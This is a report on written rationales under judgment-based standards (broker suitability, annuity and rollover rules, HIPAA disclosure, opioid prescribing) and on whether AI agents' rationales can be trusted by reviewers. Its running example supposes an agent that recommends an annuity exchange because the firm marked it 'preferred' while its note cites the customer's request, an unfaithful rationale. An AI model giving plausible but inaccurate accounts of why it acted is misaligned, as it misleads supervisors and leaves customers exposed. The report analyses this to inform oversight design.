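# Documented rationales for judgment-based compliance, and whether AI agents can write them

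## Background: rules that call for judgment, and the idea of recording the reasons

A documented rationale is a written statement of the facts, alternatives and reasons behind a decision, which the decision-maker files so that somebody can review it later. Brokers write them when they recommend an investment, hospital staff when they release a patient's records, and doctors when they choose a treatment. These people work under judgment-based standards, which are duties whose requirements depend on the facts of each case. Regulators often leave the decision to the professional and review the reasons afterwards. Several researchers now propose a similar arrangement for AI systems that act for a firm or a hospital, in which the system may act but must write down its reasons for a person to check later. How well this would work depends on whether reviewers can rely on the reasons the system writes.

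### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, as in a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, gets much of its content only when someone applies it to a case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between them as a question of costs. Rules typically cost more to create, because the lawmaker has to work out the right answers beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to use, because both the person deciding how to act and whoever later judges the act must interpret them. When people can cheaply find out what a rule requires, they are also more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content is settled after they act.

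A rule is therefore worth writing where the same situation keeps coming up, and a standard makes more sense where cases vary so much that most of the advance work would be wasted. Kaplow also separates the choice between a rule and a standard from how detailed a law is, so a rule can run to a hundred pages and still be a rule. The obstacle to coding a judgment-based standard is that somebody must know in advance which facts will count, and how much. The need for simple code is not the obstacle, because a program can hold far more conditions than any statute.

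Suitability, the duty to recommend only investments that fit the customer, shows the difficulty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates brokers and investment advisers in the United States, and its *Staff Bulletin* on their duties of care lists a dozen or so things to learn about a customer, including income, debts, age, tax status and risk tolerance. The list is explicitly open-ended. The professional must always consider cost, but recommending the cheapest product does not by itself satisfy the duty. The recommendation needs a reasonable basis, meaning grounds that would lead a competent professional to believe that it meets the standard. There may be a reasonable basis for recommending a fund that locks money up for ten years to a 40-year-old with savings elsewhere, but not to a widower who will soon have to pay for a care home.

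Minimum necessary disclosure is the duty to release no more of a patient's health information than the purpose requires. An insurer checking a claim for knee surgery may need the scans and the surgeon's notes. It usually doesn't need the psychiatric history, unless the surgeon postponed the operation because of it. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, an explanation of the duty from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), admits that guidance cannot anticipate every application. HHS lets organisations handle routine disclosures by standard protocol but requires them to review non-routine ones individually, which is roughly the division that follows from the cost argument.

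A treatment is clinically appropriate if it is right for the particular patient. An opioid dose that would be reckless for someone new to the drug may keep a long-term patient out of withdrawal. Dowell, Ragan and colleagues (2022), in *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain*, therefore tell clinicians not to treat their recommendations as inflexible standards of care. In each of these fields, one fact can change how much another matters, so even a complete list of factors would not yield a formula.

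### The agent and what it writes

An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as opening records, sending data or placing orders. The agents discussed here run on language models, many of which write a good deal of working text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Usually the final answer goes into the file. The reasoning trace may be a poor guide to how the model reached its decision. *State over Tokens* (2025), in a survey of earlier experiments, points out that a trace can read like a logical derivation and still omit factors that affected the answer.

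This report uses a recurring example in which an agent at a brokerage firm advises a retired 71-year-old customer. The customer owns a variable annuity, an insurance contract whose value rises and falls with the investments inside it. The agent recommends exchanging it for another variable annuity. The firm earns more from the new contract, which also carries a new surrender charge, a fee for taking money out during the early years.

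These facts are enough to make a supervisor suspicious, but not to show whether the advice was bad. That depends on what the old contract costs, what the new one promises, and when the customer is likely to need the money.

### Blocking the action or training the judgment

The simplest way to govern such an agent is a hard block, which stops it from taking a class of actions whatever the circumstances. For example, the firm could bar its agent from recommending any exchange that starts a new surrender charge. Nobody would have to trust the agent's judgment, and a breach would be easy to spot. *Claude’s Constitution*, in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, lists these advantages of clear rules and adds that rules make a model harder to manipulate. But the block would also stop exchanges that would have left a customer better off, and it would allow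 bad exchanges that start no new surrender charge.

In US opioid prescribing, authorities turned a standard into numbers. In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, advised clinicians to assess risk and benefit carefully before increasing a dose above 50 morphine milligram equivalents (a scale for comparing different opioids) a day, and to avoid increasing it above 90. Some states made this advice into strict dosing limits, a few as low as 30, according to *Toward Safer Opioid Prescribing in HIV care (TOWER)*, the report of a clinical trial. About half the states passed laws limiting first prescriptions for acute pain to seven days or less, and many insurers and pharmacies adopted similar policies. Dowell and colleagues, who wrote the CDC's revised guideline, conclude that rigid thresholds and other misapplications of the 2016 text contributed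 to untreated pain, serious withdrawal symptoms, overdose and suicidal behaviour. *Opioid deprescribing* also links treating the thresholds as hard limits to abrupt tapering and to patients losing their care.

The record of these limits is mixed. High-dosage prescribing fell faster after 2016, Dowell and colleagues allow that some of the policies may have helped some patients, and much of the evidence of harm was anecdotal when the TOWER trial paper summarized it. Still, the limits could cause harm because the CDC's caution concerned *raising* a dose, while a flat limit also applies to patients who have been stable on a higher dose for years and whose dose must be cut to comply.

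The other usual approach is a tuned objective, a training signal that rewards a model for weighing considerations well, with no fixed prohibition. Developers lean towards this approach. Anthropic generally favours cultivating judgment over strict rules, much as experienced professionals are trusted to work without a checklist, because it expects judgment to carry over better to situations that training did not include. It still keeps hard constraints for some especially high-stakes behaviours, as it explained when it announced the document in January 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar mixture of a small set of rules that no user can override, a larger set of defaults, and rubrics for the grey areas. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, goes further in this direction by reorganising the guidance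 around five values, so that models can exercise judgment where their instructions do not address the situation.

Anthropic acknowledges that relying on judgment comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". OpenAI accepts that no training process can cover every case, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in a new setting. Suppose that in nearly all the annuity cases used for training, the better contract was also the newer one. The agent might learn to prefer new contracts, score well in training, and then fail the 71-year-old customer. Writing the standard into the model's principles does not solve this, because someone or something still has to interpret the words. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to law, where even people doing routine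 interpretive work struggle to read natural-language rules consistently.

A tuned objective has a further drawback for a regulator, who usually wants to know about one customer. If a developer reports that the agent advises well in, say, 97 cases out of 100, a supervisor reviewing a particular exchange can't tell from that figure whether it is one of the three failures.

### Letting the agent act and recording its grounds

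The documented rationale is supposed to fill that gap. The agent may recommend the exchange but must record its reasons, which a reviewer examines later. This allows good exchanges that a hard block would prevent, and it produces a record specific to each customer, which a tuned objective does not.

Public administration has long worked this way. US agencies compile the information they considered, the alternatives they evaluated and the reasons for their choice, and courts review that file for rationality and legality, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes. Proposals for AI follow the same pattern. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents record their inputs, reasoning traces and actions in "decision journals" for later audit. In medicine, *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) presents a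 system that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave each option, so that a clinician can approve, modify or reject the order it proposes. The evaluation was retrospective, so it doesn't show how clinicians would use such a record with a patient waiting.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) works out the logic of review most fully, though its subject is the people who build and deploy AI systems, including those who give agents their standing instructions. It argues that the record should exist before anyone acts on the decision, and that the review should judge the decision rather than the outcome. Someone who made a reasonable choice that turned out badly can then point to the record in their defence. The paper adds two qualifications that apply equally to agents. First, a record makes someone answerable, but accountability requires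 that the review be able to change something. Second, irreversible decisions must be controlled before anyone acts on them, which limits what later review can do. Nobody can recall a medical history once an agent has sent it to the wrong insurer, and a customer who has switched annuities may have to pay to leave the new one.

Often, a human will approve the agent's decision beforehand, and others will review it later. Anthropic's revised usage policy requires qualified human oversight of decisions that affect health or finances, and disclosure to the people affected, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Prior approval changes less than it may seem to, because the person who approves the annuity exchange will probably read the agent's rationale, just as the later reviewer will.

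The case for relying on such records rests on four premises:

1. Writing reasons improves the decision.
2. The record shows what moved the decision.
3. A reviewer can tell good records from bad ones.
4. A convincing record is harder to produce for an unsound decision than for a sound one.

None of these is obvious when the writer is a machine, and the sections that follow test each of them.

The premises support the requirement in different ways, and it could still be justified if some of them were false. If writing reasons improves decisions, the requirement is worth having even when nobody reads them. That benefit presumably depends on timing. The SEC staff want brokers to compare alternatives early, and object to a comparison that starts after the choice is made. An agent that writes its reasons after settling on the exchange would not make a better decision by writing them.

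It is harder to assume that a language model's record shows what led to its decision. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the "reasons" for a frontier model's decision exist, if anywhere, in patterns of activation that people cannot currently interpret. Some designs avoid this problem. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system for matching patients to clinical trials in which a logic solver derives the decision and the derivation itself is the record. But a solver needs the eligibility conditions in formal terms, and the standards at issue here are hard to formalize.

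A reviewer might not need to know what moved the agent if convincing records mostly accompany sound decisions. There is some reason to expect this among human brokers. A broker who never asked when the customer would need the money has to invent an answer, which takes effort, and the customer may later contradict it. If an agent can write equally convincing notes for a sound exchange and an unsound one, with the same negligible effort, the notes no longer help a reviewer tell the two apart.

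### Sound, plausible and faithful

A decision is sound when it meets the standard, whatever anyone wrote about it. A rationale is plausible when a reader finds it convincing, and faithful when it names the factors that actually moved the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible from faithful in similar terms, defining faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. A compliance reviewer can accept somewhat less than that, since a rationale may name the right factors without describing any of the computation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. Plausibility therefore guarantees neither soundness nor faithfulness, though it is easy to infer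 both from it.

Suppose the customer asked for a guaranteed income for life, which the new annuity provides and the old one does not. Suppose also that the guarantee is worth more to the customer than the surrender charge and every other cost of switching, so the exchange is sound. The agent's note gives the guarantee as the reason, and a supervisor finds it convincing. But suppose the agent actually recommended the exchange because the firm's product list, which it opened before answering, marked the new contract as "preferred". An engineer could discover this with a counterfactual test, which changes one input and reruns the decision. With the mark removed, the agent advises keeping the old contract. It still recommends the exchange when only the customer's request for a guaranteed income is removed, but gives a different reason in the note.

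This customer has lost nothing. But the next one may have no use for a guaranteed income and still receive the same recommendation because of the same mark, with a file that reads just as well. A supervisor who believed the first note would conclude that the agent attends to what customers ask for, and would be wrong about every later case in which the mark and the customer's interest diverge. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives a courtroom example, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

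People can also give convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes someone has covertly manipulated. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites this finding as a warning about models. A faithful rationale for an unsound decision is much less of a problem for a reviewer. If the agent had written that it recommended the exchange because the firm's list marked the product as preferred, the note would have persuaded nobody, and the supervisor would have known what to fix.

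## What financial rules require firms to write down

Financial regulators treat having good grounds for a recommendation and writing those grounds down as separate duties. Every regime described here requires good grounds, but the regimes differ a good deal in what they require firms to write down. A US broker can lawfully recommend a large company's shares without making any note, but a firm can't send out an application for a variable annuity until two people have documented and signed their view that the annuity is suitable.

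### Grounds without paperwork

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces conduct rules for US brokers under the SEC's supervision. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* requires a broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is suitable. The broker must understand the product well enough to judge that it would suit at least some investors, and then that it suits this customer. A series of trades must also not be excessive together, even if each one is acceptable alone.

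The rule has no general requirement that firms write any of this down. In *Regulatory Notice 11-25*, a set of answers to firms' questions, FINRA allows a risk-based approach, where how much firms document depends on how complex and risky the investment is. A recommendation to buy shares in a large company that look underpriced generally needs no written explanation. Firms may want to take more care to document advice to hold a product whose terms reset periodically, or to hold when one security dominates the account.

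The one exception concerns FINRA's list of customer facts, which includes age, tax status and liquidity needs (how readily the customer must be able to turn investments into cash). Brokers normally have to try to obtain and analyse every item on the list. They may leave one out only if they have a reasonable basis, "documented with specificity", for believing that it is irrelevant. Requiring a written reason makes sense because an examiner who finds no entry for liquidity needs can't otherwise tell whether the broker considered them or forgot. But the requirement is lighter than the phrase suggests, because a firm may record its reason once, in its procedures, for a whole category of customers. FINRA's own examples are harmless, such as ignoring age when the customer is a company, but a category drawn too widely would excuse brokers from asking some customers for relevant information.

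FINRA also warns that examiners will worry more about a missing record when the basis for a recommendation is not evident from the recommendation itself. A missing record is therefore not automatically a breach. FINRA adds that "documentation by itself does not cure an otherwise unsuitable recommendation", and it repeats both warnings in its current guidance on the rule.

The record is therefore evidence about whether the broker met the standard, and an examiner can compare it with other evidence. Separate SEC rules require firms to record facts about each individual customer, including date of birth, employment status, income, net worth and investment objectives. If those entries describe a retired 71-year-old, the examiner can see that a note relying on twenty more years of salary is wrong, even if it is well written.

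### Regulation Best Interest and the order of the work

Since June 2020, Rule 2111 has not covered most advice to ordinary investors. Brokers' recommendations to people investing for personal, family or household purposes instead fall under Regulation Best Interest, a more demanding SEC standard. Rule 2111 still applies when a broker advises a company or a charity.

The SEC staff divided the regulation's care obligation into three parts in their April 2023 bulletin, which also covers investment advisers' similar duty. The broker must understand the investment's risks, rewards and costs, and must also understand the customer. Finally, in light of both, and after considering reasonably available alternatives, the broker must have a reasonable basis to conclude that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest.

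Whether a broker has met this obligation depends on objective facts about the recommendation and the customer at the time. An annuity exchange that suited the customer could therefore pass even if the agent recommended it because of the "preferred" mark. But the regulation also forbids brokers to place the firm's interest ahead of the customer's. That prohibition is hard to apply without asking why the recommendation was made, so a reviewer who relies on the agent's note needs it to be faithful as well as plausible.

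The staff say a broker should start with a broad range of investments that could meet the customer's objectives and then narrow it, for instance by dropping those that are hard to sell if the customer may need cash. Comparing different share classes of a single fund would probably not be enough. Brokers do not have to examine everything their firm offers, but they cannot recommend an investment just because it is the best on a short menu. If nothing on the menu is right for the customer, they should recommend none of it. The staff expect brokers to consider alternatives before choosing, not as "a retroactive exercise".

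Yet the SEC does not require anyone to record the comparison. When it adopted the regulation, it decided against a general duty to document the basis of recommendations, and encouraged brokers to choose which ones to document according to risk. SEC staff go somewhat further in their bulletin, which has no legal force of its own. They warn that without records, a firm may struggle to show that it complied or to check whether its procedures work. They consider a record particularly important when a recommendation seems at odds with the customer's objectives or creates a conflict of interest. For complex or risky products, they suggest recording the reasoning, including why a simpler alternative would not do.

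The recommendation in these cases looks questionable until somebody explains it. The exchange in the running example is one of them. But a conflict of interest also gives the writer a motive to make the explanation convincing.

The enforcement cases that the staff cite are more about whether firms considered alternatives than whether they documented them. In settled actions in 2021 and 2022, the SEC found that Rothschild Investment Corp. and O.N. Investment Management had failed to consider available money market funds that were cheaper. The funds they chose generally brought revenue-sharing payments to the firm or an affiliate. A memo listing the cheaper funds would have helped only if someone had weighed them before choosing. A comparison written afterwards can contain the same funds, fees and conclusion, so the text is poor evidence that the comparison came before the choice.

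### Signed reasons before an annuity sale

FINRA does require written grounds for deferred variable annuities, which begin paying an income at a later date. Its *2330. Members' Responsibilities Regarding Deferred Variable Annuities* applies to recommended purchases and exchanges. Regulation Best Interest also applies when the customer is a retail investor, according to FINRA's *Variable Annuities*. So if the contracts in the running example are deferred annuities, the firm has to satisfy both rules.

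The broker must first make reasonable efforts to learn about the customer, including what the annuity is for and what other investments and life insurance the customer holds. The broker then needs a reasonable basis to believe that the customer has heard about features such as surrender charges and fees and would benefit from some feature of the annuity, and that the contract and its underlying investments are suitable.

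For an exchange, the broker must also consider whether the customer would pay a surrender charge, enter a new surrender period, lose existing benefits or face higher fees, and whether the customer would gain from the new contract's improvements. The broker must also consider whether the customer has made another exchange in the past 36 months. This includes asking about exchanges at other firms during that period, and the firm must record both the inquiry and the answer.

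The broker documents and signs these determinations. FINRA explained in *Regulatory Notice 07-53*, issued when the rule had a different number, that the signed document must give the supervisor enough information to judge whether the broker complied. The supervisor is a registered principal, someone who has qualified to oversee such sales. The principal must decide before the firm sends the application to the insurer, and within seven business days after the supervisory office receives a complete application. This period originally began when the customer signed. The principal may approve the transaction only after finding a reasonable basis to believe it is suitable, and must document and sign the decision to approve or reject it.

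This procedure is stronger than simply requiring reasons. Because FINRA lists the drawbacks a broker must consider, a note that described the advantages of guaranteed income but omitted the lost benefits would be visibly incomplete. The principal also reviews the exchange while the firm can still stop it. But the principal relies heavily on the information and written argument that the broker provides.

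FINRA partly makes up for that by requiring firms to monitor how often each broker makes exchanges and to have procedures for correcting inappropriate ones. An agent that followed the "preferred" mark might write a respectable note for every customer and still stand out because it recommended so many exchanges. But the rule is written for human signatories, so a firm that used an agent would have to decide which person is responsible for the recommendation.

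Many annuities are not securities, and state insurance regulators oversee their sale. The regulators' national association, the NAIC, publishes a model regulation for annuity sales, Model 275, which applies only in states that adopt it. Most states have adopted some version. Under the 2020 revision, the salesperson must record the recommendation and its basis in writing at the time of the recommendation or sale, and must explain the basis to the customer. A customer who refuses to supply information, or who buys an annuity that the salesperson did not recommend, signs a statement acknowledging that.

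Model 275 requires insurers to have procedures for reviewing recommendations before they issue an annuity contract. Insurers may use electronic screening to select the transactions that need closer review, while FINRA requires a principal to decide on every application. Brokers can generally satisfy Model 275 by complying with Regulation Best Interest, so the model regulation matters most for fixed annuities sold by insurance salespeople.

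### Rollovers: reasons as a condition of payment

In a rollover, a saver moves retirement money from one plan or account to another, often from a former employer's 401(k) plan into an individual retirement account (IRA). A firm that advises the saver may earn nothing unless the money moves. Advisers who act as fiduciaries owe the saver a legal duty of loyalty and care, and US pension and tax law prohibits them from receiving pay that varies with their advice. An exemption called PTE 2020-02 lets them accept such pay if they meet certain conditions.

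One condition is that the firm must document the specific reasons why the rollover is in the saver's best interest and give that document to the saver before the rollover. The duty also covers moves from one IRA to another and from a commission-based account to one with a regular fee. If the customer in the running example held the old annuity as an IRA and moved the money into a new one, the firm might need to supply this document as well as the signed annuity form.

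Here, a firm that leaves out the written reason has not met the conditions of the exemption, so its pay may be unlawful even if the advice was good. The firm can correct the failure if it compensates the investor for any losses, fixes the violation within 90 days of when it learned or should have learned of it, and reports the correction to the Labor Department within another 30 days. But a written reason does not make unsuitable advice compliant under this regime either, because the firm must also act in the investor's best interest.

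The firm must also review its compliance at least once a year and produce a written report, and a senior executive must certify that the firm has a sound process. The firm must keep records demonstrating compliance for six years. The exemption does not cover advice that comes solely from software on an interactive website, without personal contact with an investment professional. An agent that advised savers on a firm's website without such contact would probably be excluded, even if it documented its reasons well.

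The exemption has survived litigation over related rules. In 2024 the Department of Labor widened its definition of a fiduciary and amended the exemption, but two federal courts in Texas suspended the changes before they took effect and vacated them in March 2026. The department's *Retirement Security Rule* (2026), which carried out those judgments, republished the exemption as it stood in 2020 and confirmed that all its conditions remain in effect. The department now regards the explanatory preamble from 2020 as vacated too. Separate guidance on what a firm should consider and document before recommending a rollover survived a court challenge, according to Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026) reported that the department does not plan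 a replacement rule.

The judgments did change who needs the exemption. Under the 1975 definition that now applies, an adviser without control over the saver's investments is a fiduciary only if the advice meets five tests. The adviser must give investment advice, give it regularly, and give it under a mutual understanding with the saver. The advice must also be a primary basis for the saver's decisions and reflect the saver's particular needs. A broker who meets a saver once and recommends a rollover will usually fail the regularity test.

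That broker therefore doesn't need the exemption and doesn't have to write the rollover document. Regulation Best Interest still requires a reasonable basis for the advice, including a comparison with the existing 401(k), but lets the firm decide whether to explain the advice in writing. If two savers received the same recommendation for the same reasons, only the one with a continuing adviser would be entitled to those reasons in writing.

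### Reports written for the client

In European law, the written rationale is mainly for the client. Under MiFID II, the EU's principal law on investment services, a firm that advises a retail client must provide a suitability report. The report sets out the advice and explains how it fits the client's objectives and circumstances, including how long they intend to invest, their knowledge and experience, their attitude to risk and their capacity to bear losses. The client should normally receive it before the transaction, but if they agree to a deal by telephone, for instance, the firm may send it immediately afterwards, provided that the client consented and could have waited for the report.

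A firm that advises a client to switch investments must also analyse the costs and benefits, and be able to show that the benefits are greater. Giving reasons in favour of the switch is not enough, because the firm must also estimate what the client gives up. The main question in the annuity example requires a similar comparison.

The UK kept these requirements when it left the EU. For pensions and life insurance policies that fall outside MiFID, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial advice, has required the report to state the client's demands and needs, explain why the recommendation is suitable, and describe any possible disadvantages. The section on disadvantages helps reviewers as well as clients. An adviser can make a persuasive case for a product without mentioning its drawbacks, but leaving this section empty gives a reviewer reason to question the report.

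A client can check some things a supervisor can't, such as whether the adviser asked about care costs or recorded the client's attitude to risk accurately. But most clients can't judge whether another contract would have been cheaper, and a document that has to be readable may leave out the calculations an expert would want.

### Australia's attempt to separate the two readers

Australia has required advisers to give retail clients a statement of advice, which sets out the advice and its basis. The government wants to replace it, partly because the document can serve the regulator as well as the client. According to the Australian Treasury (2025), the statement can contain material that the firm includes to prove its own compliance. Ministers also want advice to cost less, and in *Improving access to affordable and quality financial advice* (2025) they described the reforms as cutting red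 tape that adds cost without benefiting consumers.

Existing law already allows advisers to give a shorter record of advice (ROA) instead of a full statement in some cases (Dew, 2024, *When should an adviser use an ROA?*). An adviser can use one for follow-up advice if the client's circumstances have not changed significantly since an earlier statement. An adviser can also use one for investments of up to A$15,000, and for some advice that recommends neither buying nor selling a product. Even the short record must include the recommendations and the adviser's reasoning. In 2024 a disciplinary panel warned an adviser who had issued short records that relied on full statements from a different firm.

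The draft law of March 2025 would replace the long statement with a "client advice record" containing the scope of the advice, the advice itself, the reasons for it, the cost to the client and any benefits the provider receives. If the adviser recommended replacing a product, the record would have to disclose the resulting charges and lost benefits. The reasons should focus on why the advice is appropriate and leaves the client better off. For simple advice, an email or audio recording might be enough.

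Evidence of compliance would go into a separate file, which the firm would keep for seven years. Advisers would use their judgment about what to put in it. For simple advice, the papers they produced while working out the recommendation might be enough, without commentary on which legal duty each one satisfied. Leaving out the commentary could make the file more useful as evidence, because commentary written for an inspector tends to present the process as it should have gone. But if an agent produced both the client's record and the compliance file, a reviewer would have to check that both contained the same reasons.

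Critics doubt that the change would achieve much. Allens' *Introduction of 'Client Advice Record' and clarification on superannuation trustees' advice topics* (2025) called the new document "very similar" to the old one. Phil Anderson of the Financial Advice Association Australia complained that the drafters had worked harder on renaming the statement than on shortening it, according to Professional Planner's *Advisers left behind with DBFO fee consent deficiencies* (2026).

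The reform had stalled by May 2026. The A$1 billion collapse of the Shield and First Guardian funds had brought financial advice bad publicity and, in Anderson's view, was taking up the Treasury's drafting resources. In August the Treasury (2026) said the government would proceed with the changes to statements of advice as soon as possible. Treasury ministers were still consulting on the legislation for the wider package, and the statement of advice was still legally required. Under the 2025 draft, its replacement would start twelve months after the bill became law.

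### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Trigger | Required writing | Timing | Main reader | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2111 | Recommendation outside Regulation Best Interest | Why an omitted customer fact is irrelevant | No separate deadline | FINRA examiners | General record-keeping rules |
| Regulation Best Interest | Recommendation to a retail customer | No general duty to record reasons; staff urge it for complex or conflicted cases | No deadline for a note; staff want alternatives weighed early | Compliance staff and examiners | General record-keeping rules |
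| FINRA Rule 2330 | Purchase or exchange of a deferred variable annuity | Signed findings on suitability and, for exchanges, on costs and lost benefits | Before the application goes to the insurer; principal has seven business days | Registered principal | General record-keeping rules |
| PTE 2020-02 | Rollover advice from a fiduciary using the exemption | Specific reasons why the move is in the saver's best interest | Before the rollover | Saver, then Labor Department | Six years |
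| NAIC Model 275 | Annuity recommendation | Recommendation and its basis | At recommendation or sale | Insurer and state regulator | Each state sets the period |
| EU and UK suitability reports | Investment advice to a retail client | The advice and how it fits the client | Normally before the transaction | Client | General rules; indefinite for UK pension transfers |
| Australia, statement of advice | Personal advice to a retail client | Advice, basis, payments and conflicts | With the advice or as soon as practicable | Client | Seven years |
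| Australia, draft client advice record | Same as the current statement | Scope, advice, reasons, costs and benefits; separate compliance file | With the advice or as soon as practicable | Client; regulator for the compliance file | Seven years |

The records of the 71-year-old's exchange would therefore vary widely by country. A US firm would have a signed analysis of the surrender charge, fees and lost benefits, but might have no written comparison with other annuities. The customer might never see the analysis. A European client switching between investment funds would receive the firm's reasons, and the firm would have to be able to show that the benefits of the switch exceeded its costs. An Australian client would also receive the reasons, possibly in a document so long that the client did not read them.

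## Recording why health information was disclosed

A US hospital usually has to write less when it releases a patient's records than a brokerage does when it recommends an annuity. Health privacy law requires the hospital to document its general policies on who may see which records, but seldom requires a written reason for a particular disclosure. Some hospitals nevertheless make staff give a reason before opening a restricted record, and researchers have studied what staff write.

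### The minimum necessary standard

The duty comes from the Privacy Rule, which HHS issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule binds "covered entities", which include health insurers and most hospitals, clinics and doctors. They must make reasonable efforts to meet the standard whenever they use, disclose or request health information. A use happens inside the organisation, while a disclosure sends information outside it.

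The standard does not apply when a hospital discloses information to a health care provider for treatment. A hospital can send a patient's entire file to the surgeon who will operate, without asking how much of it the surgeon needs. HHS originally proposed applying the standard to treatment disclosures too. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's compilation, reprints the department's account of the objections. Medical commenters argued that nobody can know exactly what another clinician will need, and that edited records might omit something crucial. HHS then exempted treatment disclosures. It included mental health information in the exemption because a patient's mental health can affect the treatment of other conditions.

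HHS lists five other exemptions, for disclosures that are made to the patient, authorised by the patient, required by another law, made to enforce HIPAA, or made to comply with its administrative rules.

In the remaining cases, the procedure depends on where the information is going and how often. For uses inside the organisation, a hospital must decide which groups of staff need which kinds of information, and make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. For example, it might let on-duty nurses see the records of patients on their ward. For routine disclosures, a standard protocol might specify which part of the record goes to a transcription service. When the hospital reviews a non-routine request, it must apply its own criteria for limiting what it sends. Covered entities must limit the requests they make to each other in the same way.

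Sometimes the hospital can let the requester decide how much information is necessary. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the current rule, allows this only where it is reasonable in the circumstances. A public official must state that the request is for the minimum necessary, as must a professional, such as a lawyer, who works for the hospital. A researcher must supply documentation, usually from a review board. Another covered entity, such as an insurer, does not have to make this statement. The hospital can always decide for itself instead. Relying on the insurer saves work, but an insurer has little reason, beyond its own legal duty, to ask for less than it might use.

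### What has to be in writing

HHS first proposed that covered entities determine separately, for each use or disclosure, how much health information was necessary. The final rule replaced most of those determinations with policies, so most of the reasoning it requires is general.

Even entire medical records can be disclosed without writing a new justification each time. Under this standard, a covered entity may not use, disclose or request an entire record unless it has specifically justified the whole record as the amount reasonably necessary. In its commentary, HHS treats disclosing an entire record without a documented justification as a presumptive violation. But according to HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, a set of answers to common questions, the justification can be in the organisation's policies. A hospital could explain once why an accreditation body needs complete records and then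 send it thousands of them. FINRA similarly lets a brokerage give one reason for ignoring a customer fact across a category of customers.

Non-routine disclosures need individual review, but the rule does not require the reviewer to write down the reasoning. A hospital could therefore have only the list of criteria on file, whether it weighed a request carefully or barely glanced at it.

Section 164.528 of the rule comes closer to requiring individual reasons. It entitles patients to an accounting of certain disclosures made in the previous six years. Each entry gives the date, the recipient, a brief description of the information and a brief statement of the purpose (Federal Register, 2011). The statement must be one that "reasonably informs the individual of the basis for the disclosure" (HHS, 2007), though a copy of a written request can sometimes replace it. The patient might therefore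 learn that the hospital reported an infection to a public health agency, but not why it sent a full history rather than one test result. The accounting also leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations, which are probably the majority.

The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, tells them in its confidentiality guidance to record their reasons in the patient's record when they disclose information without the patient's consent. They must also record any steps they took to seek consent or inform the patient, or their reasons for not doing so. Ordinary sharing within the team treating the patient is different because doctors can usually rely on implied consent. When a doctor discloses information in the public interest, the reasons must concern that patient, and a reviewer can read them alongside the clinical facts the doctor had at the time.

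### Reasons staff give for opening restricted records

Hospitals can't predict who will need a record in an emergency, so many allow "break the glass" access, which lets staff override a restriction if they give a reason. A draft standard from HL7, an organisation that sets standards for health data, would have record systems log who opened the record, what they did, when, where and why. The system can capture most of this automatically, but the "why" is often only what the user chose or typed.

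In May 2009, the São João hospital in Porto introduced break-the-glass access for reports containing genetic information, which Portuguese law reserves for a defined group of professionals. The hospital initially put 11 doctors in the group. Anyone else saw a warning and could continue by claiming urgency, claiming that they belonged or should belong to the group, or typing their own reason. Their superiors received a weekly summary by email.

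*From Legislation to Practice* (Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2010) reports that users outside the group turned back in 46% of their 385 attempts during the first 15 weeks. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) gives a figure of 45% of 5,608 attempts by the end of 2012. The procedure probably deterred some unnecessary access, but the numbers may exaggerate the effect, since some users could have mistaken the warning for a fault and tried again. It's also unclear from the figures how much of the effect came from having to give a reason and how much from the warning about consequences.

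The reasons were not very informative. In the 3,071 accesses where users continued, they claimed urgency in 40%, claimed membership of the group in 27%, and typed their own reason in 33%. In about half of the typed reasons, users wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test, which a reviewer could at least check. One user typed the same sentence 124 times, and another chose the membership option all 131 times.

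These users may have been telling the truth. The approved group was probably too small, since people outside it made 91% of all attempts after the change, and a doctor who orders a test normally has a good reason to read the result. But if one of the 124 accesses was improper, the identical sentences would not help a reviewer find it.

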